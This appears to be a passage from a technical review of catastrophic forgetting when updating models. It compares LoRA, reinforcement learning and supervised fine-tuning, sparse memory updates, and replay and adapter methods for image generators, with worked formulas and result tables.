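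A model that forgets less can also be less accurate overall. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained BERT, a small, older language model, on a series of tasks. Forgetting was 19.9% with full fine-tuning and 0.6% with LoRA, but full fine-tuning still gave higher final average accuracy, 64.5% against 59.5%.

Some of the disagreement may come from differences between the models. *A Dynamical Theory of LoRA in Continual Learning* (2026) analyses a simplified network mathematically and finds that LoRA protects the old task only while the network's units have not yet specialised in it. Once they have, LoRA reuses them and forgets as much as full fine-tuning.

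LoRA remains a sensible choice for saving memory. In *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026), it caused the least forgetting among methods that train few weights in 9 of 12 settings. A maintainer with enough memory for full fine-tuning should first try full fine-tuning at a lower learning rate.

### Training on the model's own answers

Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of answers that someone else has supplied. In reinforcement learning, which RaPO also uses, the model learns from rewards for its own answers. GRPO, a common method, has the model write a group of answers to each question and computes for each answer

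A = (R − R̄) / σ

where R is the answer's reward, and R̄ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. If two of eight answers are right and earn a reward of 1, and the rest earn 0, each right answer gets A = 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training raises or lowers the probability of an answer in proportion to A.

Suppose a user asks for half of 7. The model answers "3.5" with a probability of 0.3, "7/2" with 0.1 and "3" with 0.6. The first two answers are equally correct, so any split of probability between them would make the model fully accurate. It could drop the wrong answer and keep the ratio between the correct ones, which gives 0.75, 0.25 and 0. Or it could always write "7/2", as it would learn to do from a textbook that uses only fractions.

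The KL divergence shows which solution lies closer to the starting model. Here it is the sum of each new probability times the logarithm of new over old:

- Keeping the ratio: 0.75 × ln(0.75/0.3) + 0.25 × ln(0.25/0.1) = 0.92
- Always "3.5": ln(1/0.3) = 1.20
- Always "7/2": ln(1/0.1) = 2.30

The lowest divergence of any perfect solution is 0.92. Reinforcement learning tends to end near that minimum because it trains the model mostly on answers the model already gives. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer, the first step raises the score of "3.5" by 0.18 times the step size, and that of "7/2" by only 0.06 times the step size. Further steps would favour "3.5" even more, but the divergence would not exceed 1.20. With supervised fine-tuning, the divergence depends on which answers are supplied.

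In *Continual Learning with RL for LLMs*, Wolfe attributes the difference to the two losses. The supervised loss becomes very large if the model gives almost no probability to even one answer in the data, so the model has to cover them all. A model trained with reinforcement learning can give "7/2" no probability and still receive the full reward.

### RL's Razor

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, tested whether this closeness explains why reinforcement learning causes less forgetting. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B on mathematics, chemistry questions and using software tools, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. They tried dozens of settings for both reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning, and compared the best results. As the models improved at their new tasks, scores on unrelated tests hardly changed with reinforcement learning but fell with supervised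 fine-tuning, most steeply when the new task was mathematics.

They then looked for a measurement that predicts forgetting, using a network small enough that they could repeat the experiment many times. The network had learned to recognise clothing and to tell even digits from odd ones. Any digit of the right kind counted as a correct answer, so for an image of a 4, the network could answer "2" as well as "4". They trained it further on the digits and measured what it forgot about clothing.

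The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the original and updated models' answers on the new task. In the small network, a curve based on it accounted for 96% of the variation, while measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for at most 58%. In the language models, the divergence accounted for 71%. A maintainer can compute it without any old data. This divergence averages over the original model's answers, while the mathematical argument for reinforcement learning concerns the reverse direction. The reverse direction predicted forgetting almost as well in the small network, at 93%.

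Two further experiments suggest that closeness matters more than reinforcement learning itself. When Shenfeld and colleagues gave the small network the correct labels closest to its existing predictions, supervised fine-tuning caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. On the chemistry questions, training a model only on its own correct answers worked about as well as GRPO. A method that trained on right and wrong answers written by others caused about as much forgetting as supervised fine-tuning. A maintainer could therefore get much of the benefit by repeatedly sampling answers from the current model and fine-tuning on the correct ones.

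Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, reported a similar contrast over a longer sequence. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which answers questions about images, on seven sets of questions in turn. Supervised fine-tuning left its average accuracy at 54.0%, compared with 62.9% when it was trained on all seven together. Its score on MMMU, a general test that includes images, fell from 52.1% to 40.1%. Reinforcement learning came close to the accuracy of joint training and raised the MMMU score to 54.2%.

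The learning rate for reinforcement learning was ten times lower, which reduces forgetting by itself, so the comparison is not entirely fair. Lai and colleagues instead attribute the reduced forgetting to the way reinforcement learning skips questions that are too hard. If all eight answers in a group are wrong, each earns the average reward, so A is zero and the question has no effect on the model.

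The same mechanism makes reinforcement learning a poor way to teach news. If the model gives "Silva" a probability of 0.001 as the football club's coach, a group of eight answers has only a 0.8% chance of including the name, and groups without it teach the model nothing about Silva. Reinforcement learning suits skills the model already shows some of the time and that a program can check. It also takes more computation per question, since the model has to write every answer it trains on.

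### Losses that the average hides

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, dispute that reinforcement learning is safe from forgetting. The data sets in the experiment by Lai and colleagues were two to seven years older than the model, so its pretraining data may have included similar material. Luo and colleagues instead used five recent sets of questions, on subjects such as medicine, navigation and financial charts, and found that reinforcement learning caused serious forgetting from one task to the next. The RaPO experiments had also shown forgetting of 13 points with reinforcement learning alone.

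They argue that the divergence on the new task predicts forgetting only when the old and new tasks are similar. What limits the loss is the divergence on the old task:

fall in the old score ≤ B · √(H·D/2)

B is the range of possible rewards, H is the maximum number of tokens in an answer, and D is the average divergence per token on the old questions. If rewards run from 0 to 1, answers have up to 100 tokens and D is 0.0002, the score on the old questions can fall by at most 10 percentage points. A small divergence on new questions gives no such guarantee. GRPO often includes a KL penalty, but it has the same weakness as learning without forgetting, because it covers only the new questions. In their tests, it failed to reduce forgetting and made the model learn less.

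Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *CFA* that even training on a single subject can cause large losses. They trained Qwen3-VL models with two, four and eight billion weights on navigation, medical images or puzzles, then gave them ten other tests. In the worst case, the score on a test that involves counting objects in pictures fell by 67%. The average over all ten tests stayed nearly flat because the models improved at science and reasoning.

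They therefore report the worst-k average, which is the average of the k worst changes in test scores. If three scores change by −60%, +20% and +40%, the overall average is zero, but the worst-1 average is −60% and the worst-2 average is −20%. A maintainer can calculate this from any set of test scores.

Content-free anchoring (CFA), a proposed remedy, penalises changes in the model's predictions on sequences of random tokens. Before the update, the original model processes these sequences once, and the developer stores a summary of its predictions. The penalty is small if the update only shifts probability to a word of similar meaning. It has the most weight where the original model's predictions were split between a few likely tokens.

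For the smallest model, these were the largest falls on any of the ten tests, in per cent:

| New subject | GRPO alone | With CFA |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 40.5 | 3.5 |
| Medical images | 67.4 | 0.3 |
| Puzzles | 24.8 | 9.1 |

With CFA, the largest fall on any test ranged from 0.1% to 9.1% across the nine combinations of size and subject. Every rival method run on all nine lost at least 36% on some test. CFA lengthened each training step by about 11%, compared with 37% for GRPO's KL penalty. In supervised fine-tuning, CFA also reduced the worst fall on the medical task from 78.8% to 9.1%.

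Surprisingly, random tokens can protect the ability to count objects in pictures. Kumar and colleagues argue that anchors must respond to the same weight changes as the old abilities but need not resemble them in content. Real images and text worked better than random tokens with 320 sequences, but random tokens worked as well with 640. But their theory predicts that protecting abilities closely related to the new task requires anchors with relevant content.

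These results concern skills, mostly in models that process images. In four text-only models, reinforcement learning caused far less forgetting to begin with. Nobody has shown that random tokens protect individual facts such as the composer's birthplace.

### Updating a few memory slots

*Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) presents a method designed specifically for learning new knowledge. The model has 1.3 billion weights, and a memory layer replaces one of its ordinary layers. The memory contains a million slots, each a list of trainable numbers. For each token, the layer runs four separate searches, each of which finds the 32 slots that best match the current hidden state, and combines the contents of those slots.

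Some slots serve many purposes, such as grammar, so changing every slot that a new fact uses still causes forgetting. The method gives each slot a score borrowed from document search:

score = (c/C) · ln((M + 1)/(m + 1))

Here c is the number of times the new batch uses the slot, C is the batch's total number of uses, M is the number of batches in a sample of ordinary text, and m is how many of those use the slot. Lin and colleagues used 1,000 ordinary batches. Suppose a slot accounts for 4% of the uses in a batch about Silva and appears in 9 of the 1,000 ordinary batches. Its score is 0.04 × ln(1,001/10) = 0.18. A slot that accounts for 8% but appears in all the ordinary batches scores zero. Training changes the highest-scoring slots, 500 at a time for single facts, and leaves the rest of the model fixed.

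Researchers taught a model 1,000 trivia facts one after another, using rewordings of each, then tested it on NaturalQuestions, a set of general-knowledge questions. Its score fell by 89% with full fine-tuning, 71% with LoRA and 11% with sparse memory fine-tuning, which taught it as much new knowledge as the other two methods. The researchers varied the settings of all three methods, so a single badly chosen learning rate does not explain the gap. They used a different optimiser for the sparse method, but it still caused less forgetting when all three used AdamW.

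The percentages look more dramatic than the underlying scores because the ordinary model started at only about 0.14 out of 1 on NaturalQuestions. The experiment also used single facts without replay, the conditions under which other methods do worst. With a stream of Wikipedia passages and varied rewordings, full fine-tuning and LoRA learned much better, though they still forgot more than the sparse method.

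The main obstacle is that most models have no memory layers. Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, added them to Qwen-2.5-0.5B by replacing parts of three layers. This discarded trained weights and made the model worse, so they had to train the new memory on general instructions before training it on anything else. The model then learned trivia questions within a few hundred steps and forgot less than with full fine-tuning. A maintainer would also want to compare the result with the original Qwen model, since the replacement may have erased some knowledge. The best rule for choosing memory slots differed between the two sets of questions they tried.

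Lin and colleagues acknowledge that retrieval already works for facts like these. They hope sparse updates will let models learn from experience at tasks such as programming, where the right help is harder to look up, but they have not tested this.

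## Forgetting in image generators

After an update, an image generator may blur an earlier subject, blend it with a newer one or leave it out of the picture. It may also draw the subject well, but always in the same pose and light. *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting and Mode Collapse in Text-to-Image Diffusion via Latent Replay* (2025) points out that these models must produce rich and varied images. One good picture is therefore poor evidence that a model has retained what it learned before the update.

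In many experiments, researchers teach a generator personal subjects, such as a user's dog, one after another from a few photographs each. Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Crafting Your Evolving Dreams*, report that forgetting tends to be worse when the subjects are alike, as when a model learns a golden retriever after a labrador. In *Continual Personalization for Diffusion Models*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) show that subjects can also merge. A model trained with one earlier method drew a horse that looked like a dog it had learned, although the prompt did not mention the dog.

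### What the measures miss

Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares two sets of images, usually generated images and real photographs. An image-recognition network turns each image into a list of numbers, and FID compares the averages and the spread of these numbers. With only one number per image, it would be

FID = (m₁ − m₂)² + (s₁ − s₂)²

where m₁ and m₂ are the averages of the two sets and s₁ and s₂ their standard deviations. Lower is better. Suppose the photographs have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. A generator with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 has lost half its variety, and its FID is 1. A generator with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 2 has kept its variety but drifted, and its FID is also 1. Coverage, the share of real images that have a generated image close by, helps to tell these cases apart.

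Researchers check whether a generator can still draw a particular dog by comparing its pictures with the original photographs. In *Continual Concept Personalization in Diffusion Models via Residual-Space Adaptation*, Liu, Simsar and colleagues (2026) average the cosine similarity over every pair of a generated picture and a photograph. They measure forgetting as the fall in this average from when the model learned the subject to the end of training. The measure cannot detect a loss of variety, because a generator would score highest on similarity by producing the same picture every time, the one closest to the photographs on average.

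The score also depends on the network that computes the similarities. Liu and colleagues tested several networks on sorting photographs of 101 subjects into groups. DreamSim, which draws on human judgements of similarity, placed 95.6% correctly, compared with 93.9% for CLIP, a network that matches images with text, and 92.0% for DINO, which learned from images alone. But a variant of CLIP reached 95.4%, and the test used intact photographs rather than the damaged pictures that a generator produces after forgetting.

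People notice differences that CLIP scores barely reflect. When Liao and colleagues asked ten people to compare the outputs of six methods, they chose the new method's pictures as closest to the subjects 59.8% of the time, and those of Mix-of-Show, an older method, 20.2%. The two methods' CLIP scores were within two points of each other. The test compared methods with one another, so it does not measure how much any of them forgot.

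For the CLIP scores, Liao and colleagues generated 50 images per prompt and kept the best. A model that draws a subject correctly one time in ten has a 99.5% chance of producing at least one correct image in 50 tries, so a maintainer should score every image to detect partial forgetting.

### Replaying a few photographs of a face

Wang, Qi and Sengupta (2024), in *Continual Learning of Personalized Generative Face Models with Experience Replay*, updated models of five celebrities' faces. They used StyleGAN, a generative adversarial network (GAN) that turns a list of numbers, called a code, into a face. A GAN learns to make images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. For each celebrity, they trained the model on ten videos in sequence, using 20 images from each video for training and 10 for testing. In the runs with experience replay, half of the training images came from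 a small store of earlier training images.

They filled the store either at random, with every past video represented if there was room, or by a rule based on the convex hull. The convex hull of a set of codes contains every weighted average of them. For example, the hull of (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4) is a triangle that contains (1, 1), which is half the first code plus a quarter of each of the others. StyleGAN's images change smoothly as the code changes, so a model that still draws the faces at the three corners well will probably draw those between them well too, and storing an image at (1, 1) adds little.

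Real codes have far more dimensions, and a few images rarely enclose the rest. The procedure therefore tries up to 5,000 random selections and keeps the one whose hull lies closest to the other available images. These are the results for new pictures of the celebrities, averaged over the five:

| Stored images | Selection | Average FID during the updates | Forgetting (rise in FID) |
|---|---|---|---|
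| None | – | 124.7 | 96.7 |
| 3 | Random | 97.6 | 61.3 |
| 3 | Convex hull | 91.5 | 49.3 |
| 5 | Random | 87.8 | 46.1 |
| 5 | Convex hull | 86.6 | 41.7 |
| 10 | Random | 79.2 | 25.2 |
| 10 | Convex hull | 79.8 | 29.2 |
| Training on all images together | – | 82.1 | – |

Choosing three images with the convex hull reduced forgetting by a fifth compared with choosing them at random. With ten images, enough for one from every video, random choice did slightly better. FID normally needs thousands of images and is unreliable with the few dozen available here, but a measure of facial identity showed the same pattern.

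Choosing photographs by convex hull took 40 minutes per update, compared with three seconds for choosing at random. Wang and colleagues estimate that keeping one photograph from each daily update for five years would take about 9 gigabytes. Most maintainers can spare that much storage, so they could keep one random photograph per update and skip the search. Careful selection is more useful when privacy or a small device limits how much can be stored.

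Ye and Bors (2025), in *Lifelong Scalable Generative System via Online Maximum Mean Discrepancy*, also choose stored images for variety, but they use a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image by removing the noise in steps. Their system starts a new group of stored images when incoming images differ enough from every existing group. Its FID averaged 54.1 on four collections of simple images, compared with 84.7 for another diffusion model.

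### A fixed generator with small additions

A developer can avoid forgetting altogether by never changing the original generator. Cong, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *GAN Memory with No Forgetting*, froze a GAN trained on faces and gave it a small set of extra numbers for each new collection of images. Most of the network consists of filters, small grids of weights that respond to local patterns. The method changes each filter W to

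W′ = γ · (W − μ)/σ + β

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the filter's own weights, and only γ and β come from training on the new images. A filter with the weights 1, 2 and 3 becomes −1.22, 0 and 1.22 after the subtraction and division. With γ = 0.5 and β = 1, the result is 0.39, 1 and 1.61. The weights still rise in even steps, but their strength and level have changed.

A three-by-three filter has nine weights but needs only two new numbers, a scale γ and a shift β, which largely explains why the additions come to about 20% of the weights that full fine-tuning would train. Compression cut the share to 7.3% with comparable results. The face generator was trained to generate flowers, cathedrals, cats, brain scans, chest X-rays and anime characters. The scales mainly controlled texture and structure, and the shifts controlled colour. As with LoRA, removing the additions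 restores the original model, and training on cats cannot affect the numbers stored for flowers.

StyleCL, which Kappiyath, Garg and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Lifelong Learning in StyleGAN through Latent Subspaces*, needs smaller additions. For each collection, it learns which region of StyleGAN's code space to draw from, plus small adaptors for what the original generator lacks. This takes 1.08 million new weights per collection, compared with 4.21 million for GAN Memory. Kappiyath and colleagues compared both with MerGAN, which updates a single generator and replays its own earlier images. The table gives FID, with coverage in brackets:

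| Images | MerGAN | GAN Memory | StyleCL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 45.1 (0.49) | 24.0 (0.71) | 18.5 (0.77) |
| Churches | 31.4 (0.18) | 37.9 (0.11) | 17.4 (0.41) |
| Cats | 53.5 (0.20) | 53.2 (0.32) | 34.4 (0.41) |
| Brain scans | 78.8 (0.29) | 45.8 (0.55) | 29.4 (0.82) |
| Chest X-rays | 58.5 (0.11) | 58.8 (0.30) | 25.8 (0.75) |
| Anime faces | 39.8 (0.09) | 16.2 (0.38) | 12.4 (0.39) |

On chest X-rays, MerGAN and GAN Memory have almost the same FID, but GAN Memory covers nearly three times as many of the real images. A maintainer who looked only at FID would miss the difference in variety.

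GAN Memory did worse than MerGAN on churches, so a generator that forgets nothing can still produce poor images. Image quality depends heavily on the original training. When Kappiyath and colleagues started StyleCL from a generator trained on brain scans, its FID on churches was 55.5, which improved to 11.7 when they started from one trained on the far more varied ImageNet. StyleCL also has to be told which collection each request belongs to, and the amount it adds to the generator grows with every new collection.

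### Personal subjects in diffusion models

Most recent experiments use Stable Diffusion 1.5, a diffusion model that draws from a written prompt. Kaushik, Devulapally and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Less by Learning Together through Concept Consolidation*, compared several remedies after a model had learned ten subjects and styles. The scores are CLIP similarities, where higher is better:

| Method | Similarity to the subject | Match with the prompt |
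|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 73.7 | 70.0 |
| LwF | 74.1 | 73.4 |
| EWC | 75.9 | 72.7 |
| C-LoRA | 76.9 | 73.6 |
| CIDM | 78.0 | 74.8 |

EWC achieved about half of CIDM's gain in similarity, and LwF almost none. C-LoRA penalises new low-rank updates that disturb earlier ones, while CIDM stores a separate low-rank update for every subject and combines them when generating an image. Kaushik and colleagues' own method scored 79.8 and 75.4, but it trains on each subject separately and then combines them all, so its task is not quite the same.

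Liao and colleagues penalise changes only to weights that matter for both the new subject and an earlier one. The penalty keeps these weights close to those of the previous version, to protect the subjects already learned, and to those of the original model, to protect its general ability to generate images. Without the penalty, the score for similarity to single subjects fell from 74.9 to 73.1.

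In *CLASP*, Gromski, Krukowski and colleagues (2026) train a second network that takes a short code for a subject and produces the low-rank update needed to draw it, so they don't have to store an update for each subject. When this network learns a new subject, a penalty keeps its outputs for all the old codes close to what they were. The penalty covers the old subjects directly, unlike the one in LwF, and the codes take almost no space.

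On the same ten subjects and styles, similarity measured with DINO fell by 0.136 with plain fine-tuning, 0.023 with CIDM and 0.006 with CLASP. After 50 subjects, similarity for the first ten had fallen by 0.060 with CLASP and 0.165 with LwF. But on SDXL, a larger model, CLASP's image similarity was 2.6 points below CIDM's published result.

Another approach gives each subject its own directions in the model's layers. *SeqLoRA* (Parsa, Simsar and colleagues, 2026) requires each new low-rank update to respond only to input directions at right angles to those of earlier updates. The average loss in DINO similarity was 0.022 after 8 subjects and 0.013 after 32, so it did not grow with the number of subjects. Training took about 11 minutes per subject, compared with 78 seconds for methods that train subjects separately and merge the updates later.

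Parsa and colleagues also measured leakage, the similarity between one subject's part of a picture and photographs of the other subjects in it. SeqLoRA had the lowest leakage, 0.203, compared with 0.223 to 0.234 for the other methods, although some of them made the subjects more recognisable. For subjects that looked alike, the right-angle rule reduced leakage from 0.434 to 0.386. For a varied group, leakage was below 0.08 with or without the rule.

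Under this rule, a layer eventually runs out of directions. A layer with 768 inputs has room for 192 subjects if each takes four. Liu and colleagues saw a similar limit when they taught 101 subjects to Stable Diffusion with DyRA, a method first developed for language models. In one setting, important layers had no unused directions left after about 77 subjects, and the last 20 subjects scored 0.011 lower than the average of all 101. A setting that used fewer directions per subject avoided this.

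With ordinary LoRA, similarity measured with DreamSim fell by 0.037 on average. Fixing one of LoRA's two matrices at random for each subject removed this loss. This method is simpler than DyRA and did nearly as well, with a final similarity of 0.644 compared with 0.650 for the best version of DyRA, so a maintainer could try it first.

### Which findings carry over

Replay works in image generators as it does in language models, and it needs fewer stored examples when they are varied. Similar subjects interfere with each other more, as expected if overlapping gradients cause forgetting. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) helps somewhat, while learning without forgetting (LwF) again does little when the new material differs from the old. Keeping the original weights fixed and adding new ones also works, provided the system can select the right added weights.

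None of these studies updates a large generator on years of new photographs, so they cannot show how much replay such an update would need. They also do not test whether brief retraining would bring back a vanished subject, or whether reinforcement learning causes less forgetting in image generators. *T2I-ConBench* (2025) provides a test of whether a generator loses the ability to combine things it learned separately, such as an astronaut and a person riding a horse.

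The models are also old. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026) dates Stable Diffusion 1.5 to October 2022, while *GenOlympiad* (2026), a test of leading image models, lists GPT-Image-2.5 among this year's releases. The results may not hold for current generators, which can differ greatly in size and design.

### Ageing in pictures

An image generator's knowledge has aged when it draws last season's football shirt, a discontinued phone or a politician as they looked ten years ago. Old photographs stay on the web, so a generator may tend to draw an outdated design even if its training data includes the new one.

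*IA-T2I* (2025) presents a method for giving image generators reference images from the internet. Its test set is the closest thing to a measurement of how a generator's knowledge ages. Of the 240 hand-made items, 60 concern things that appeared after March 26, 2025, the date of GPT-4o's latest update at the time. The set can be used to test whether a reference image helps with unfamiliar subjects, but not to measure how quickly a generator's knowledge becomes outdated.

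Replacing an old generator with a newer one can also make the output less useful as training data. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* reports that an object detector trained on pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 11.9 on real photographs, while one trained on pictures from Qwen-Image, released in August 2025, scored 3.1. Different developers made the two generators, so the drop is not forgetting, but a maintainer who switches models should test for such losses too.

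No published study seems to have plotted an image generator's accuracy against the date of the things it draws. A maintainer could collect photographs of a sports club's shirt from each season, have the model draw the current shirt many times, and find the season that the drawings resemble most. Repeating this for products and public figures would give a rough effective cutoff for images.
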